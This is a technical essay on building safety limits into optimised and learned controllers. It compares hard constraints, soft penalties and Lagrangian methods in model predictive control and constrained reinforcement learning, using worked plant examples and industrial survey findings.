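# Hard Constraints and Penalty Terms for Safety in Learned Objectives

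## Objectives, limits and penalties

Many automated systems choose their actions by optimising an objective, a number that measures how well things are going. A heating controller may minimise the energy it uses. A robot trained by reinforcement learning (RL), in which software improves its behaviour by trial and error, maximises a reward that its designers compute from what it does. Neither objective covers safety unless someone adds it, and a designer has roughly three ways to do that. The designer can forbid the bad outcome, so that the optimiser searches only among actions that avoid it. The designer can instead add a penalty term, which lowers the reward (or raises the loss, the quantity that training minimises) whenever the outcome occurs. The third way is to state a limit and let the training procedure find how large a penalty keeps the system within it.

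Process engineers have faced the choice between hard constraints and penalty terms for decades. *Model Predictive Control* (Seborg et al., 2011) reports that research groups at Shell Oil and the French firm ADERSA independently developed model predictive control (MPC) in the 1970s, and that a main reason was the need to respect limits. An MPC controller uses a model to predict the plant's behaviour, optimises that behaviour subject to limits, applies only the first control step, and then repeats the calculation with new measurements. Reinforcement learning (RL) researchers face the same choice but use different terms, some of which, especially "hard", mean different things to different people.

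### Limits and prices in symbols

A hard constraint is a requirement that no admissible solution may violate, whatever the system would gain by violating it. The solutions that satisfy every hard constraint make up the feasible set. If no solution satisfies them all, the set is empty and the problem is infeasible. A soft constraint is a limit that the system may exceed, with a stated penalty in the objective. A slack variable measures the excess, and the designer chooses a fixed penalty coefficient that sets the penalty per unit of excess. A Lagrange multiplier also weights a constraint in the objective, but the problem determines its value. It is the weight at which the best solution to the weighted objective meets the limit, if such a weight exists.

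Let f(x) be the quantity to minimise and g(x) ≤ 0 the limit. (Maximising a reward is the same as minimising its negative.) The hard version minimises f(x) over the feasible set, meaning every x with g(x) ≤ 0. The soft version minimises f(x) + ρ·p(s) subject to g(x) ≤ s, where s ≥ 0 is the slack, ρ is the penalty coefficient, and p sets how the penalty grows with the slack. Because slack is penalised, the optimum uses as little as possible, so s = max(0, g(x)). Whether the optimum satisfies the limit depends on the shape of p.

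### A plant with one limit

Suppose a plant's operators want a temperature variable x near 10, so the controller minimises (x − 10)². For safety, x should not exceed 6. With this limit as a hard constraint, the controller chooses x = 6, the permitted value closest to 10.

If a quadratic penalty replaces the hard constraint, the controller minimises (x − 10)² + ρ(x − 6)² above the limit. Setting the derivative to zero gives x = (10 + 6ρ)/(1 + ρ). A penalty coefficient ρ of 1 puts x at 8, halfway between the operators' target of 10 and the safety limit of 6. A coefficient of 9 gives 6.4, and 99 gives 6.04. The excess over the limit is 4/(1 + ρ), which shrinks as ρ grows but never reaches zero.

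If the penalty is instead proportional to the excess, the controller minimises (x − 10)² + k(x − 6) above the limit. This gives x = 10 − k/2 until x reaches the limit of 6 at k = 8. Raising k further leaves x at 6.

| Penalty coefficient | x with quadratic penalty | Charge per extra unit at that x | x with linear penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8 |
| 8 | 6.44 | 7.11 | 6 |
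| 9 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6 |
| 99 | 6.04 | 7.92 | 6 |

The number 8 is the Lagrange multiplier. At x = 6, the objective falls at a rate of 8 per unit increase in x, so if the penalty is below 8 per unit, a small breach still lowers the sum of the objective and the penalty. Loosening the limit to 6.1 confirms this rate, since the best value of (x − 10)² falls from 16 to 15.21, or about 0.8 for a tenth of a unit.

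The two penalties have different slopes at the limit, x = 6. The linear penalty has its full slope from the start, while the slope of the quadratic penalty, 2ρ(x − 6), starts at zero. Under the quadratic penalty, the first small excess therefore adds almost no penalty but gains 8 per unit, so x moves past the limit until the penalty per extra unit equals the gain. *ElastiQP* (Morton, Arrizabalaga and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a fast optimiser for robot control, gives the same reason for small violations under quadratic penalties even when every limit is attainable.

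### Exact penalties and their conditions

An exact penalty is one that, above some finite coefficient, gives the same solution as the hard constraint whenever the constraint can be met. Nocedal and Wright's textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* sets out the general theory. A linear penalty is exact once its coefficient exceeds the largest multiplier. A quadratic penalty is generally not exact at any coefficient, although its marginal penalty at the solution tends to the multiplier as the coefficient goes to infinity (the third column of the table approaches 8). Raising the quadratic coefficient narrows the remaining gap, but very large coefficients make the function steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, and many numerical methods then perform poorly.

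Linear penalties have their own problem, because the user has to know how large the multiplier is. *Path Following in the Exact Penalty Method of Convex Programming* (2012) lists this as one of the obstacles to their wide use: the multipliers are usually unknown in advance, so the user must solve the problem repeatedly with rising coefficients. In the plant, the damage from too low a coefficient is gradual, because (x − 10)² flattens out near 10. It is abrupt in Nocedal and Wright's one-variable example, which minimises x subject to x ≥ 1. The multiplier there is 1, and with any coefficient below 1 the solution runs off to minus infinity.

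The coefficient of a one-sided penalty only has to be large enough. Setting it too high does no harm, because the penalty is zero below the limit. A multiplier needs exactly the right value, because the Lagrangian, the function in which it appears, adds λ(x − 6) on both sides of the limit and so also rewards staying below it. With λ = 8 the plant stays at 6, but with λ = 10 it stays at 5, which is colder than safety requires.

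The guarantee is weaker for learned models. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), gives two conditions for an exact penalty. Each constraint's coefficient must exceed its multiplier, and there must be a set of multipliers for which no setting of the model's parameters scores better than the constrained optimum once the constraints, weighted by those multipliers, are added to the objective. The plant meets the second condition because its objective is a simple bowl. A neural network's loss does not have that shape, and in practice nobody can check the condition across all possible parameters. The linear penalty still seems to help. When *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026) compared linear and quadratic penalties on a network that reconstructed and classified handwritten digits, some linear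 setting beat every quadratic one on both accuracy and the number of constraints satisfied, except for one quadratic setting that largely ignored the constraints.

The shape of the penalty also matters when limits conflict. Morton and colleagues describe a robot backed into a corner with an obstacle moving towards it, so that it must hit either a wall or the obstacle. An optimiser that treats both walls and the obstacle as hard limits reports that the problem is infeasible and returns no command. Linear penalties produce a command that breaks only limits in the conflict, and the coefficients determine which. If the walls have larger coefficients, the robot hits the obstacle. Quadratic penalties spread small violations across many limits, including some that were never in conflict.

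### Limits over many steps

Plants and robots act repeatedly under uncertainty. RL describes this with a Markov decision process, in which the system is in some state s, takes an action a, collects a reward r(s, a) and moves at random to a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost c(s, a) and a limit d. Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the standard reference, and the publisher Routledge describes its subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays down and throughput up. In the usual notation the problem is to choose a policy π that

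maximises E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

E is the average over all randomness, including the policy's own choices, and γ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. The goal is to find a policy that maximizes reward while keeping its expected accumulated cost at or below d. The feasible set is now a set of policies, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) makes the usual assumption that it contains at least one policy.

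Lagrangian methods handle a constraint by training the learner on a penalty with an adjustable weight, the multiplier λ. For any λ, the best response is the policy that maximises the penalised reward r − λc, and Kushwaha and colleagues interpret λ as the price of violating the constraint. During training, these methods raise λ while the estimated cost is above the limit d and lower it when the cost is below.

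A limit can nevertheless select behaviour that no fixed penalty would. Suppose a delivery robot can take a slow route with a cost of 0 or a fast route with a cost of 100 and 50 more units of reward, and its average cost per trip must not exceed a limit d of 25. The best policy takes the fast route on a quarter of its trips, chosen at random. If the penalty per unit of cost is below 0.5, the fast route always scores better, and if it is above 0.5, the slow route does. At exactly 0.5 the two routes tie, so every mix of them scores the same. Optimal policies in CMDPs sometimes have to randomise like this. Because the limit applies only to the average, single trips can exceed it, and here one trip in four has a cost of four times d.

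### Three senses of "hard"

Engineers and researchers would all call that limit of 25 a constraint, and some would call it hard. They may mean that the problem statement requires the limit to be met, that it is met on average over many runs, or that it is met at every step of operation.

The three senses of "hard" differ for the plant if disturbances push x one unit above or below the value the controller aims for, with equal probability. A controller whose model omits the disturbances solves the hard problem and aims for 6. The limit is hard in the problem statement, but the real x is 7 half the time. If the designer instead limits the expected excess to 0.5 per step, aiming for 6 satisfies that limit too. The limit is then hard in expectation, but the breaches are the same. The strictest sense requires x to stay at or below 6 at every step, so the controller must aim for 5. This raises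 the average of (x − 10)² from 17 to 26.

Many limits in industrial control are hard only in the problem statement. Seborg and colleagues point out that an MPC controller imposes its output limits on predicted values, so the actual output may violate them even when the predicted output does not. Using a stricter formula cannot correct an inaccurate model. *GP--RL--MPC* (2026) similarly warns that, for a chemical process with a soft limit inside a hard outer bound, penalties on nominal predictions do not guarantee that the plant will stay within those limits when it is disturbed.

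*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) shows that controllers can break limits they are designed to treat as hard. The researchers simulated a house in Brussels with a heat pump and tested three controllers with hard comfort limits on temperature, one using MPC and two using RL. All three broke the limits. Over test episodes of 14 days, the MPC controller accumulated 4.34 kelvin-hours of violation, and the RL controllers 7.49 and 12.65. Some violation was unavoidable, because an episode could start outside the limits and the house had no cooling. The RL controllers were trained towards an expected total violation of zero, which would have required no violation at any step, since violations cannot be negative. No policy could meet that target, so in all ten training runs the multiplier on violations climbed to the researchers'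 cap of 100, which turned the hard constraint into a soft one with a large coefficient. Ordinary RL controllers with a fixed coefficient of 100 stayed closer to the limits than the two constrained ones, with 3.80 and 5.17 kelvin-hours of violation.

A policy can meet a limit on expected cost and still have some episodes with very high costs. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of 90 runs with a cost of 0 and 10 with a cost of 100, which average 10, well below a limit of 25. They then tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with that limit, and the worst tenth of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on average, so they are poor evidence that a policy can meet the limit and still have very costly episodes. The clear example is one algorithm on one task, which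 had a mean cost of 19 and an average of 139 in its worst tenth of episodes, but it had nearly stopped doing the task.

Averaging can hide high costs within a run as well as between runs. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, note that low early costs can offset high later ones, so a robot may be within its limit as measured from the start and still face an unacceptable collision risk once it reaches a crowded passage. They therefore bound the expected future cost again after every history the robot can reach. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes another stricter constraint, which requires the accumulated cost of a run to stay under the limit with probability 1. Low-cost runs then cannot offset high-cost ones, but a run may still incur all its permitted cost in a short period.

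*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, the expected cost of each policy stays under the limit, but this guarantee does not cover each individual run.

A stepwise hard constraint requires c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d at every step t, with no averaging. Kushwaha and colleagues list robot torque, vehicle distance and reactor pressure among the quantities that need this kind of constraint, and observe that designers often enforce such limits with a mechanism outside the learned policy.

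### Graceful failure

All of these arrangements can fail, so how they fail also matters. A failure is graceful if the harm is small, brief, noticed and reversible, which gives four things to measure.

The kelvin-hours in the Brussels study are the number of degrees outside the limits multiplied by the time spent there. This is convenient for ranking controllers, but it hides the size and duration of each violation. A house that is half a degree too cold for eight hours and one that is eight degrees too cold for half an hour both score four kelvin-hours, although the second is much harder to tolerate.

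How the designer writes a limit partly determines whether anyone finds out when the system can't meet it. With a hard constraint, the solver reports that the problem is infeasible, which serves as an alarm but gives the controller no command to execute. With slack variables, the controller still gets a command, and the slack values record which limit was exceeded and by how much, though someone has to read that record. If the designer folds the penalty into a single reward, engineers see only a lower total, which could equally come from a slow day, unless they log the penalty separately.

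Limits on average cost are least suited to irreversible harm. A cold house can warm up again, but excess torque can wreck a robot's joint the first time it occurs, and a reactor that exceeds its pressure limit once may explode. An expected-cost limit would let a long period of safe operation offset that single violation, as long as the expected cost stayed under d.

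## Process control: which limits are fixed and which are softened

Qin and Badgwell (2003) explain in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* that the most profitable operating point for a refinery or chemical plant often lies where several constraints meet, so a controller has to keep the plant close to those limits without crossing them. Steadier control is profitable mainly because it lets operators move a target closer to a limit. In one of the first applications of model predictive control, on a refinery distillation column, a higher flow of the lighter product brought a benefit of $150,000 a year.

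Qin and Badgwell began collecting data from MPC vendors in mid-1999 and counted more than 4,600 applications. Refining made up 67% of those that the vendors classified. Their survey describes how the industry settled its conventions, but the software may have changed in the quarter of a century since.

### One control cycle

Process engineers sort a plant's variables into inputs, outputs and disturbances. The controller sets the inputs, such as valve positions and flow rates, to control the outputs, such as temperatures, pressures and compositions. Disturbances, such as a change in the feed, also affect the outputs, but the controller can't change them. In a refinery, an MPC controller typically runs about once a minute. Slower optimisers above it set economic targets, and simple feedback loops below it adjust the valves every second.

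At the start of each cycle, the controller reads the inputs, outputs and measured disturbances, together with a status flag for each sensor. It then corrects its predictions. If the model predicted 180 degrees and the sensor shows 183, most of the surveyed products add 3 degrees to every future prediction. Next the controller determines which part of the plant it can control in this cycle, since a valve may have reached its stop or an operator may have taken it out of service. It also checks for outputs that respond almost identically to the inputs, such as the temperatures of neighbouring trays in a distillation column, because controlling them separately would require violent valve movements.

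Two optimisations follow. The steady-state optimisation looks for the resting point closest to the economic targets that respects the limits. The dynamic optimisation plans a series of input moves towards that point, of which the controller applies only the first. With some variation between products, the dynamic problem is to

minimise Σ (‖y − y_ref‖²_Q + ‖s‖²_T) + Σ (‖u − u_target‖²_R + ‖Δu‖²_S)

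subject to the model's predictions and to

y_min − s ≤ y ≤ y_max + s, with s ≥ 0,

u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max,

Δu_min ≤ Δu ≤ Δu_max.

Here y stands for the outputs, u for the inputs, Δu for the change in the inputs from one cycle to the next, and s for the slack variables. The first sum runs over the predicted future and the second over the planned moves. Each term is a weighted sum of squares, with the weights in Q, T, R and S. The objective penalizes outputs that leave their reference path, outputs beyond their limits, inputs away from their targets, and abrupt moves. T contains the penalty coefficients on violations, which correspond to ρ in the one-variable plant.

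The slack loosens only the output limits. The input limits have no slack, so the optimizer cannot violate them to improve other terms in the objective. Designers can also choose whether to soften each limit individually. *Assessment of Input Output Dead Times Impact on Tuning Procedures* describes a formulation in which a nonnegative coefficient multiplies the slack in each constraint, and setting that coefficient to zero makes the limit hard.

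### Input limits and output limits

Qin and Badgwell found three ways of writing a limit in commercial products: hard constraints, soft constraints (usually with a quadratic penalty), and setpoint approximations. In a setpoint approximation, the controller treats the limit as a target and penalises deviations on both sides of it, but the penalty has a significant weight only when the output is close to the limit. If the controller predicts a violation, it raises the weight sharply to bring the output back. Once the output is within its limit, the ordinary target applies again.

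Every product in the survey allowed hard limits on each input's maximum, minimum and rate of change, partly for physical reasons. *Infeasibility Handling in Constrained MPC* (Afonso and Galvão) gives the example of a valve, which cannot open beyond 100%, so the plant cannot carry out a plan that needs 110%. Rate limits prevent violent movements, and range limits keep the simple loops below the controller in a region where they can still respond.

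The controller can also easily satisfy any sensible hard limits on inputs, because it chooses the inputs itself. PFC, a product from ADERSA, did so without constrained optimisation. It computed the best inputs as if the limits did not exist and then cut back any that exceeded them. This keeps the inputs within range but reduces performance somewhat.

Output limits are harder to honour because the controller sets a valve and can only influence the temperature, which also depends on the feed, the weather and anything else the model leaves out. All the surveyed products used soft output limits in the dynamic optimisation except Aspen Technology's DMC-plus, which used setpoint approximations. Three products offered optional hard output limits, which Qin and Badgwell advise engineers to use carefully.

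Many output limits are also preferences. Afonso and Galvão distinguish physical limits from operating limits, which the plant's operators set and which are usually tighter. For example, a reactor may make more of the valuable product within a certain temperature range, and leaving that range for ten minutes costs money but does no damage. Other output limits concern safety. In *Soft Constrained Model Predictive Control with Robust Stability Guarantees*, Zeilinger, Morari and Jones (2014) group critical bounds for safe operation with the physical limits and would allow hard constraints for them. A hard constraint does not ensure that the controller can meet the bound, which is one reason plants also have independent shutdown systems.

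### When no action meets every limit

In the plant with a temperature target of 10 and a safety limit of 6, a disturbance can make the output limit impossible to meet. Suppose the controller sets a cooling valve and the temperature is x = 10 − u + d, where u is the amount of cooling, between 0 and 5, and d is the disturbance. Normally d is 0, and u = 4 holds x at 6. If hotter feed raises d to 2, full cooling brings x down only to 7, so no permitted input meets the limit. A hard limit then makes the problem infeasible, and the solver returns no valve position. If the limit is soft and the penalty coefficient is high enough, the controller opens the valve fully, with a slack of 1.

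*Linear MPC with Optimal Prioritized Infeasibility Handling* (Vada, Slupphaug and colleagues, 2001) lists disturbances, operator intervention, modelling errors and plant failures as causes of infeasibility. Early industrial controllers handled infeasibility poorly. Qin and Badgwell describe one example, QDMC, which Shell engineers presented in 1983. It handled hard input and output limits systematically, but engineers had no clear way to make it recover when a disturbance left it without a solution.

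One remedy is to ignore the output limits for the first part of the prediction. Afonso and Galvão give an algorithm for finding the shortest such period. It solves the problem without output limits and finds when the outputs come back within range. It then restores the limits one step earlier at a time until no solution exists, and the controller uses the last plan that worked. Zeilinger and colleagues warn that removing limits in this way can lead to large violations. The controller applies only the first move of each plan, which falls in the period without limits. Softening the limits instead lets the designer tune the size of the violation.

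### Why a hard output limit can destabilise a plant

A hard output limit can make a stable control loop unstable even while the problem still has a solution. The plant then swings more and more widely instead of settling.

Nikolaou's *Model Predictive Controllers* gives an example in which the controller's model omits a short delay. The controller samples every 0.1 time units, the real plant responds 0.15 units late, and a hard constraint requires the next predicted output to lie between −1 and 1. After a step disturbance of 1.70 or less, the output returns to its target. After a disturbance of 1.75 or more, it oscillates with growing amplitude. Without the output limit, the same controller stabilises the plant after a disturbance of any size.

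In the model, one unit of input moves the output by about 0.095 within a sampling period, so correcting the output by one unit in a single period requires an input change of more than 10 units. Because of the delay, the next measurement doesn't yet show the effect of that change, so the controller makes another large correction. The output overshoots when both take effect.

Other plants go unstable even with a perfect model, because their outputs first move in the wrong direction. Engineers call this an inverse response. In a boiler, extra cold feedwater collapses steam bubbles and so lowers the water level before raising it. A very simple plant of this kind has

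next output = 2 × (previous input) − (current input) + d.

If the controller raises the input from 0 to 1 and keeps it there, the output drops by 1 for one cycle and then settles 1 above where it started.

Now suppose the output must not exceed 0 and a lasting disturbance d of 1 arrives. An input of −1 would permanently cancel the disturbance, but lowering the input first pushes the output further up, and a hard limit on the next output forbids that. The input must therefore be at least 1, then at least 3, then 7, then 15, and so on until the valve reaches its stop. If the controller plans many steps ahead, the optimisation is infeasible as soon as the disturbance arrives, because no plan with a bounded input keeps the output at or below 0.

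In Nikolaou's second example, the plant has an inverse response and there is no modelling error. Without an output limit, a controller that plans one move over a long enough horizon stabilises the plant. With a hard limit on the output two steps ahead, the loop is unstable. As the horizon gets longer, each step multiplies a deviation by a factor that approaches 1.45 if the controller plans one move and 2.63 if it plans two.

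De Oliveira and Biegler (1994), in *Constraint handing and stability properties of model‐predictive control*, show that an output limit adds feedback terms to the control law when the plant is at that limit, and that some combinations of active limits make the loop unstable whatever the tuning parameters. Their remedy is to soften the limits with an exact penalty, which gives the controller the same stability characteristics as the corresponding controller without constraints. Designers usually find how much softening a loop needs by trial and error. *Output Constraint Softening for SISO Model Predictive Control* instead gives a condition they can check for a plant with one input and one output, and *On the Effect of Constraint Softening on the Stability and Performance* treats the softening weights as an uncertainty in a standard stability calculation.

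Softening limits does not make every control loop stable. Zeilinger and colleagues note that standard soft-constrained controllers generally have no stability guarantee, and the difficulty is greatest for plants that are unstable without control. Nikolaou simulates such a plant with a simple controller whose output, which is the plant's input, must stay between −1 and 1. The plant remains bounded after a step disturbance of 0.26, but becomes unstable after a step of 0.5 or a temporary pulse of 0.26. Softening a limit on the plant's output would not widen the range available to its input.

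Zeilinger and colleagues therefore keep every input limit hard and require each plan to end in a region from which the controller can stabilise the plant without exceeding those limits. The plant may still violate other limits in that region. With this condition, they prove stability even for unstable plants, provided the plant starts in a state from which such a plan exists.

### Large violations and long ones

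When the controller cannot avoid a violation, it may still be able to make the violation smaller by letting it last longer. In the inverse-response plant, the input must end at −1, and moving it there raises the output. If the controller makes the whole move at once, the output rises to 2 for one cycle and then returns to 0, whereas spreading the move out lowers the peak but keeps the output above the limit for longer.

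| Cycles above the limit | Lowest possible peak | Sum of the excesses at that peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 1.14 | 3.43 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 5.16 |

For n cycles, the lowest peak is 1 + 1/(2ⁿ − 1). A penalty on the sum of the excesses favours a single large violation, while a penalty on the largest excess favours a long, low one. A designer who chooses the shape of the penalty for numerical convenience is therefore also choosing, without noticing, how the plant fails.

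*Tutorial* (Rawlings, 1999) shows the same conflict between the size and duration of a violation in a simulated system with an inverse response. A controller that minimised the duration produced a high peak, and one that minimised the peak produced a long violation. Rawlings traces the conflict to the plant itself, so a better controller cannot remove it. In many other plants, both can be small at once. Where they conflict, he recommends plotting the best attainable combinations of size and duration for different starting conditions and letting the user choose among them. The right choice depends on the damage a violation would do. A vessel near its bursting pressure needs a low peak, whereas a product that goes slightly off specification may tolerate a high peak if it is brief.

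Afonso and Galvão summarise a 1999 paper by Scokaert and Rawlings on the same problem. One method in the paper minimises the duration of the violation first and its peak second, which avoids needlessly large peaks. For soft constraints, Scokaert and Rawlings proposed penalising the sum of the squared violations instead of the peak, to shorten the violation.

Afonso and Galvão compare the two approaches on a simulated vehicle that moves without friction. It starts at position 1.5, above the upper limit of 0.5, and may accelerate by at most 0.01 per time unit. The minimal-time controller brought the vehicle within all its limits sooner than a soft-constrained controller with moderate weights. With lower weights, the soft-constrained path was closer to the one the vehicle would take with no position or speed limits.

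Designers can also vary the penalty along the predicted path. *Handling State and Output Constraints in MPC Using Time-dependent Weights* (Hovd and Braatz, 2004) did this for two plants with inverse responses and reduced the output violations. With suitable weights, the plant followed the controller's plan, whereas ordinary MPC often revises its plan at each cycle.

### Ranking the limits

Engineers often know that one limit matters more than another without knowing how much more. Qin and Badgwell describe this as a practical difficulty with large controllers, where engineers must turn dozens of requirements into one consistent set of weights. They also object that soft constraints lead to some violation of every limit. Quadratic penalties, which most of the surveyed products used, do have this effect, but a linear penalty with a weight above a certain threshold allows violations only when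 the limits cannot all be met.

Vendors responded by ranking the limits. When a problem became infeasible, PFC and another ADERSA product, HIECON, dropped the lowest-ranked hard output limits. DMC-plus optimised the highest-ranked outputs first in its steady-state calculation, then held that result fixed while it optimised the next rank.

Vada and colleagues distinguish four classes of constraint:

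- Non-relaxable hard constraints hold under all circumstances. Physical limits belong here.
- Relaxable hard constraints express wishes. The controller loosens them only if it cannot satisfy all the hard constraints together.
- Soft constraints also express wishes, but the controller may violate them at any time for a penalty.
- End-point constraints require the unstable part of the predicted motion to have died out by the end of the plan. Without them the controller loses its stability guarantee.

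Their method ranks the relaxable constraints strictly and compares sets of violations lexicographically, the way a dictionary orders words. In their example, violations of 0.10, 0.01 and 10,000 are better than violations of 0.10, 0.011 and 0. The top-ranked violations are equal and the second is smaller by 0.001 in the first set, so the third is ignored. A strict ranking therefore favors higher-ranked constraints however large the lower-ranked violations get, and only the non-relaxable limits stop those violations from becoming enormous.

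Vada and colleagues tested the method on a simulated refinery fractionator, a distillation column that separates gasoline and diesel. The model has four temperatures, five valve positions and a 30-second cycle. They ranked the relaxable limits as follows.

| Rank | Limit |
|---|---|
| 1 | Top vapour temperature at most 107.5 °C |
| 2 | Middle vapour temperature at most 219.5 °C |
| 3 | Top vapour temperature at least 106.5 °C |
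| 4 | Middle vapour temperature at least 218.5 °C |
| 5 | Top reflux valve at most 5% open |
| 6 | Top pump-around valve at most 55% open |
| 7 | Middle pump-around valve at most 55% open |
| 8 | Top pump-around tee valve at most 67% |
| 9 | Middle pump-around tee valve at most 75% |

Ranks 1 and 2 protect product quality, and ranks 3 and 4 keep the more valuable product out of the less valuable one. Within each pair, the top of the column comes first because the researchers assumed that gasoline was worth more than diesel. An input can also have a soft limit if it lies inside a hard one, as the valve limits at the bottom of the table do. The top pump-around valve, for instance, should stay below 55% but may open to 80%.

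The researchers then applied a sudden disturbance that put the top vapour at 106 °C and the middle vapour at 221 °C, both at the edge of the ranges that could not be relaxed. The controller's first plan broke the limits at ranks 2, 3 and 9. One cycle later, only the limit at rank 9 was broken, and from the second cycle onwards the plant met every limit.

This shows that the method works on a problem of realistic size, but it is a mild test. The researchers used one disturbance and did not run an ordinary soft-constrained controller for comparison. They tried the ranking with 185, 45 and 9 levels, and all three versions gave the same response.

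### Whether weights can reproduce a ranking

Vada and colleagues call it difficult, "if possible at all", for a designer to choose weights for a soft-constrained controller that respect a strict ranking from every starting state. Their own method still uses weights, but an algorithm computes them before operation, one for each ranked limit. In each cycle, the controller first minimises the weighted sum of the violations and then runs ordinary MPC with the limits loosened by the resulting amounts. Their companion paper proves that suitable weights exist for every state from which loosening the relaxable limits can restore feasibility. In the fractionator, 179 of the 185 weights equalled the minimum value of 1, and the largest was 113.9.

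These weights work partly because the penalty is linear. Suppose two limits conflict so that their violations must add up to 2. A strict ranking puts the whole violation on the lower-ranked limit. Linear penalties do the same whenever the higher-ranked limit has the larger weight. With quadratic penalties and weights of 100 and 1, the higher-ranked limit is still violated by about 0.02, and no finite weights reduce this to zero.

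The weights must also reflect how much reducing one violation increases another. If reducing the violation of the top-priority limit by one unit increases the violation of the lower-priority limit by 50, the ratio of the first limit's linear weight to the second's must exceed 50. Because the plant's model is linear, only a finite number of such cases can arise (167 for the fractionator), and the algorithm can find weights that cover all of them.

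This first calculation also includes only the violations. An ordinary soft-constrained controller adds them to its control objective, where they are traded off against the other terms. In the plant with a target of 10 and a limit of 6, a linear coefficient of 10 holds the limit, because the objective falls by only 8 per unit there. If the operators move the target to 20, the objective falls by 28 per unit at the limit, so the same coefficient no longer holds it and x rises to 15.

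The doubt is therefore justified for quadratic penalties, and for any fixed weights if the plant's state can be arbitrarily far from its target. But large enough weights do exist for linear penalties when a linear plant stays within a bounded operating range, because the competing gains are then bounded too. *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000) covers this use of exact penalties. The practical obstacle is finding the weights. Rawlings notes that engineers could in theory calculate a conservative bound on the multipliers, but in practice use approximate values from computational experience.

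Very large weights are also risky. If nine ranks were separated by factors of 100, their weights would span sixteen orders of magnitude, about as many digits as standard computer arithmetic carries. The weights computed for the fractionator span only two orders of magnitude. Where the ranking is strict, handling the violations in a separate calculation is sounder.

### Switching off and reading the slack

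In Qin and Badgwell's survey, the controllers DMC-plus and Honeywell's RMPCT switched themselves off immediately if they lost the measurement of an output marked as critical. If the output was not critical, they used the model's prediction instead and kept running. DMC-plus also switched off, with a warning message, if it could not find a steady state for a quantity such as a tank level, which keeps rising or falling unless the flows in and out balance. It also switched off if its planned path ended far from the steady-state target.

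Switching off an MPC controller is reasonable only if something else can take over. When the controller stops, the simple loops below it keep running, and operators set their targets by hand. Qin and Badgwell nevertheless prefer a controller that stays on and controls whatever it still can. For the tank level, they suggest a soft constraint so that the controller keeps acting to reduce the violation, since the disturbance may fade or an operator may widen an input limit. This is persuasive when the measurements are good and the plant is only short of capacity, but much less so after a critical sensor has failed, because the controller would then be acting on uncorrected predictions. A sensor that drifts within its normal range is worse still, since most of the surveyed products did not detect such faults, and a hard limit on a drifting temperature reading holds the process at the wrong temperature.

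Rawlings accepts soft output limits in the dynamic optimisation, where violations are temporary, but opposes them in the steady-state calculation. If no steady state satisfies the output limits, he wants the controller to report a "process exception", because with softened limits it would aim for a state that violates them indefinitely. Four of the surveyed products, including DMC-plus, softened output limits in that calculation. A designer can combine the two approaches by computing the softened target and raising an alarm whenever its slack is above zero.

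As a working rule, engineers should fix the limits on the inputs the controller sets and soften the limits on the outputs it only influences. The penalty should be steep enough that an output exceeds its limit only when this is unavoidable. If limits may conflict and some matter more than others, engineers should rank them. They should not rely on the controller alone to enforce any output limit whose breach would be a disaster.

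Infeasibility may mean that the plant lacks capacity, someone has entered contradictory limits, or the model is wrong. With soft limits, operators can narrow down the cause by reading the slack together with the inputs. In the cooling example with d = 2, a slack of 1 with the valve fully open means the plant has run out of cooling, and someone has to reduce the feed or find more cooling. With a quadratic penalty and a coefficient of 1, the same disturbance leaves x at 8, a slack of 2, while the valve supplies only 4 of its 5 units of cooling. Here the penalty coefficient is too low.

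## The case for pricing safety in the reward

Process engineers combine penalties on a plant's outputs with hard limits on its inputs. A designer who trains a controller by reinforcement learning can instead put every safety concern into the reward as penalty terms with fixed coefficients. Standard algorithms maximise a single number, so they need no modification.

Safety also involves trade-offs, since a car allowed no risk of collision could never drive. By choosing a penalty coefficient, the designer specifies how much risk to accept for a given amount of progress. A designer who avoids choosing one still ends up with some trade-off, but it isn't written down.

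A graded penalty also separates small violations from large ones. Suppose a robot arm may press with at most 10 newtons, and the untrained policy presses with 40. If every violation carries a penalty of 1, easing off to 30 newtons doesn't reduce it, and the learner gets no signal that less force is better until it happens to try 10 or less. If the penalty is 1 per newton of excess, the same change reduces it by 10.

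In theory, a fixed penalty can satisfy the limits of a constrained Markov decision process as well. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, add the cost accumulated so far to the state, so that the policy can depend on how much of the allowance remains. Any run that exceeds the limit then loses λ times its total cost. With an infinite λ, the best policy never exceeds the limit in any run. A finite λ keeps the average cost within the limit if it is at least

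(Ψ* − Ψ̄) / φ*.

Here Ψ* is the best expected reward with no limit, Ψ̄ is the best expected reward if no run may exceed the limit, and φ* is the limit minus the largest amount that runs within the limit can contribute to the expected cost.

The delivery robot's fast route earns 50 more at a cost of 100, and its average cost limit is 25, so the formula gives a coefficient of 50/25 = 2. A fast trip then gains 50 and loses 200, so the robot always takes the slow route. Its average cost is 0, which meets the limit, but it gives up the fast trips that the limit would allow. Jiang and colleagues also give a bound for limits on how often a run may exceed its allowance. If at most 10% of trips may exceed it, the bound requires a coefficient of at least 20. Both bounds are higher than this robot needs, since any coefficient above 0.5 keeps it on the slow route.

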